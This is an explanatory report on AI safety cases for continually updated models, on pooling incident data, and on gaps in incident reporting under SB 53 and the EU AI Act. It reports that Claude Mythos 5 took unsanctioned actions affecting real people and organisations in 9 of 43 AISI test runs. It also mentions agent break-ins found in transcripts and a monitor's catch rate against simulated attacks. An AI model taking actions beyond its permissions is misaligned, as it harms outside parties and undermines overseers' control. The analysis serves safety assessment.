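The paper proposes four reusable patterns for AI safety cases, including one for systems that developers continually update and redeploy. This pattern would link the claims in a safety case to current measurements, so that new test results and monitoring data update the argument. A registry would store approved versions so that auditors could compare systems and trace changes. This would help an assessor find the claims that an update has undermined, but the assessor would still need one of the statistical methods to decide how much weight to give an old operating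 record.

The paper also notes that AI developers often infer that a new model is safe by comparing it with an existing system that nobody formally certified. Showing that the new model is no worse than such a system is little evidence of whether either is safe enough.

In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a template for updates to autonomous systems. It requires separate arguments that the planned changes are adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. At each step, the assessor lists "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be wrong, and tries to answer them.

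Some people doubt that data from earlier versions of machine-learning components can be reused, which would rule out pooling. Anthropic argues for using earlier models' records when the models' training and behaviour are similar. That is reasonable for a small update that testers have compared closely with its predecessor, but not pooling is safer for a large jump in capability.

### The data that nobody has to publish

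Applying the statistical methods to real AI models requires each model version's exposure in tasks where the incident was possible, and its number of incidents at each level of severity. It also requires knowing how many incidents monitoring misses and when safeguards or permissions changed. Developers publish some of this information, but not in a form that can be combined.

| Information needed | Examples of what developers and testers have published |
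|---|---|
| Exposure of each model version | Google's token count for Gemini 4 Neon; Anthropic's description of Opus 4.6 as having "many users and many use cases" |
| Tasks in which an incident was possible | 43 test runs of Claude Mythos 5; about 141,000 test transcripts from Claude models |
| Incidents by severity | Accounts of individual incidents |
| Share of incidents that monitoring catches | 91% of 187 simulated attacks for one of Anthropic's monitors |

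The break-in rate depends heavily on which transcripts count as exposure. Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The first search found three in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Even that figure combines several models, so we can't tell from it whether the newest model is worse than earlier ones.

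The best count for a single model comes from an AI Security Institute test that deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the institute had run the same test on the previous model, with the same tools and instructions, an assessor could estimate the growth ratio for this behaviour. The 21% rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers, because the institute tested the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

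Anthropic also acknowledges that it knows less about how outside organisations use its models than about its own use. A developer can count the tokens it processes for a customer, but it may not know whether an agent could delete the customer's files or whether a person approved each step. Customers would have to supply some of the exposure data.

Laws on incident reporting don't fill these gaps. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its definition mostly covers events that cause death or injury, so an AI agent's break-in to a company's network might not qualify if nobody was hurt. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries that anonymize and combine the incidents, so it will be hard to match them to particular models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents,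 and its code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

Neither law requires developers to report how much customers used each model. A developer with no incidents has nothing to report, so regulators would receive no data about its record. To calculate even the simplest bound, 3/T, they would have to ask every developer for T for each model version. Developers may regard these figures as commercially sensitive, but they could give them to a regulator in confidence.
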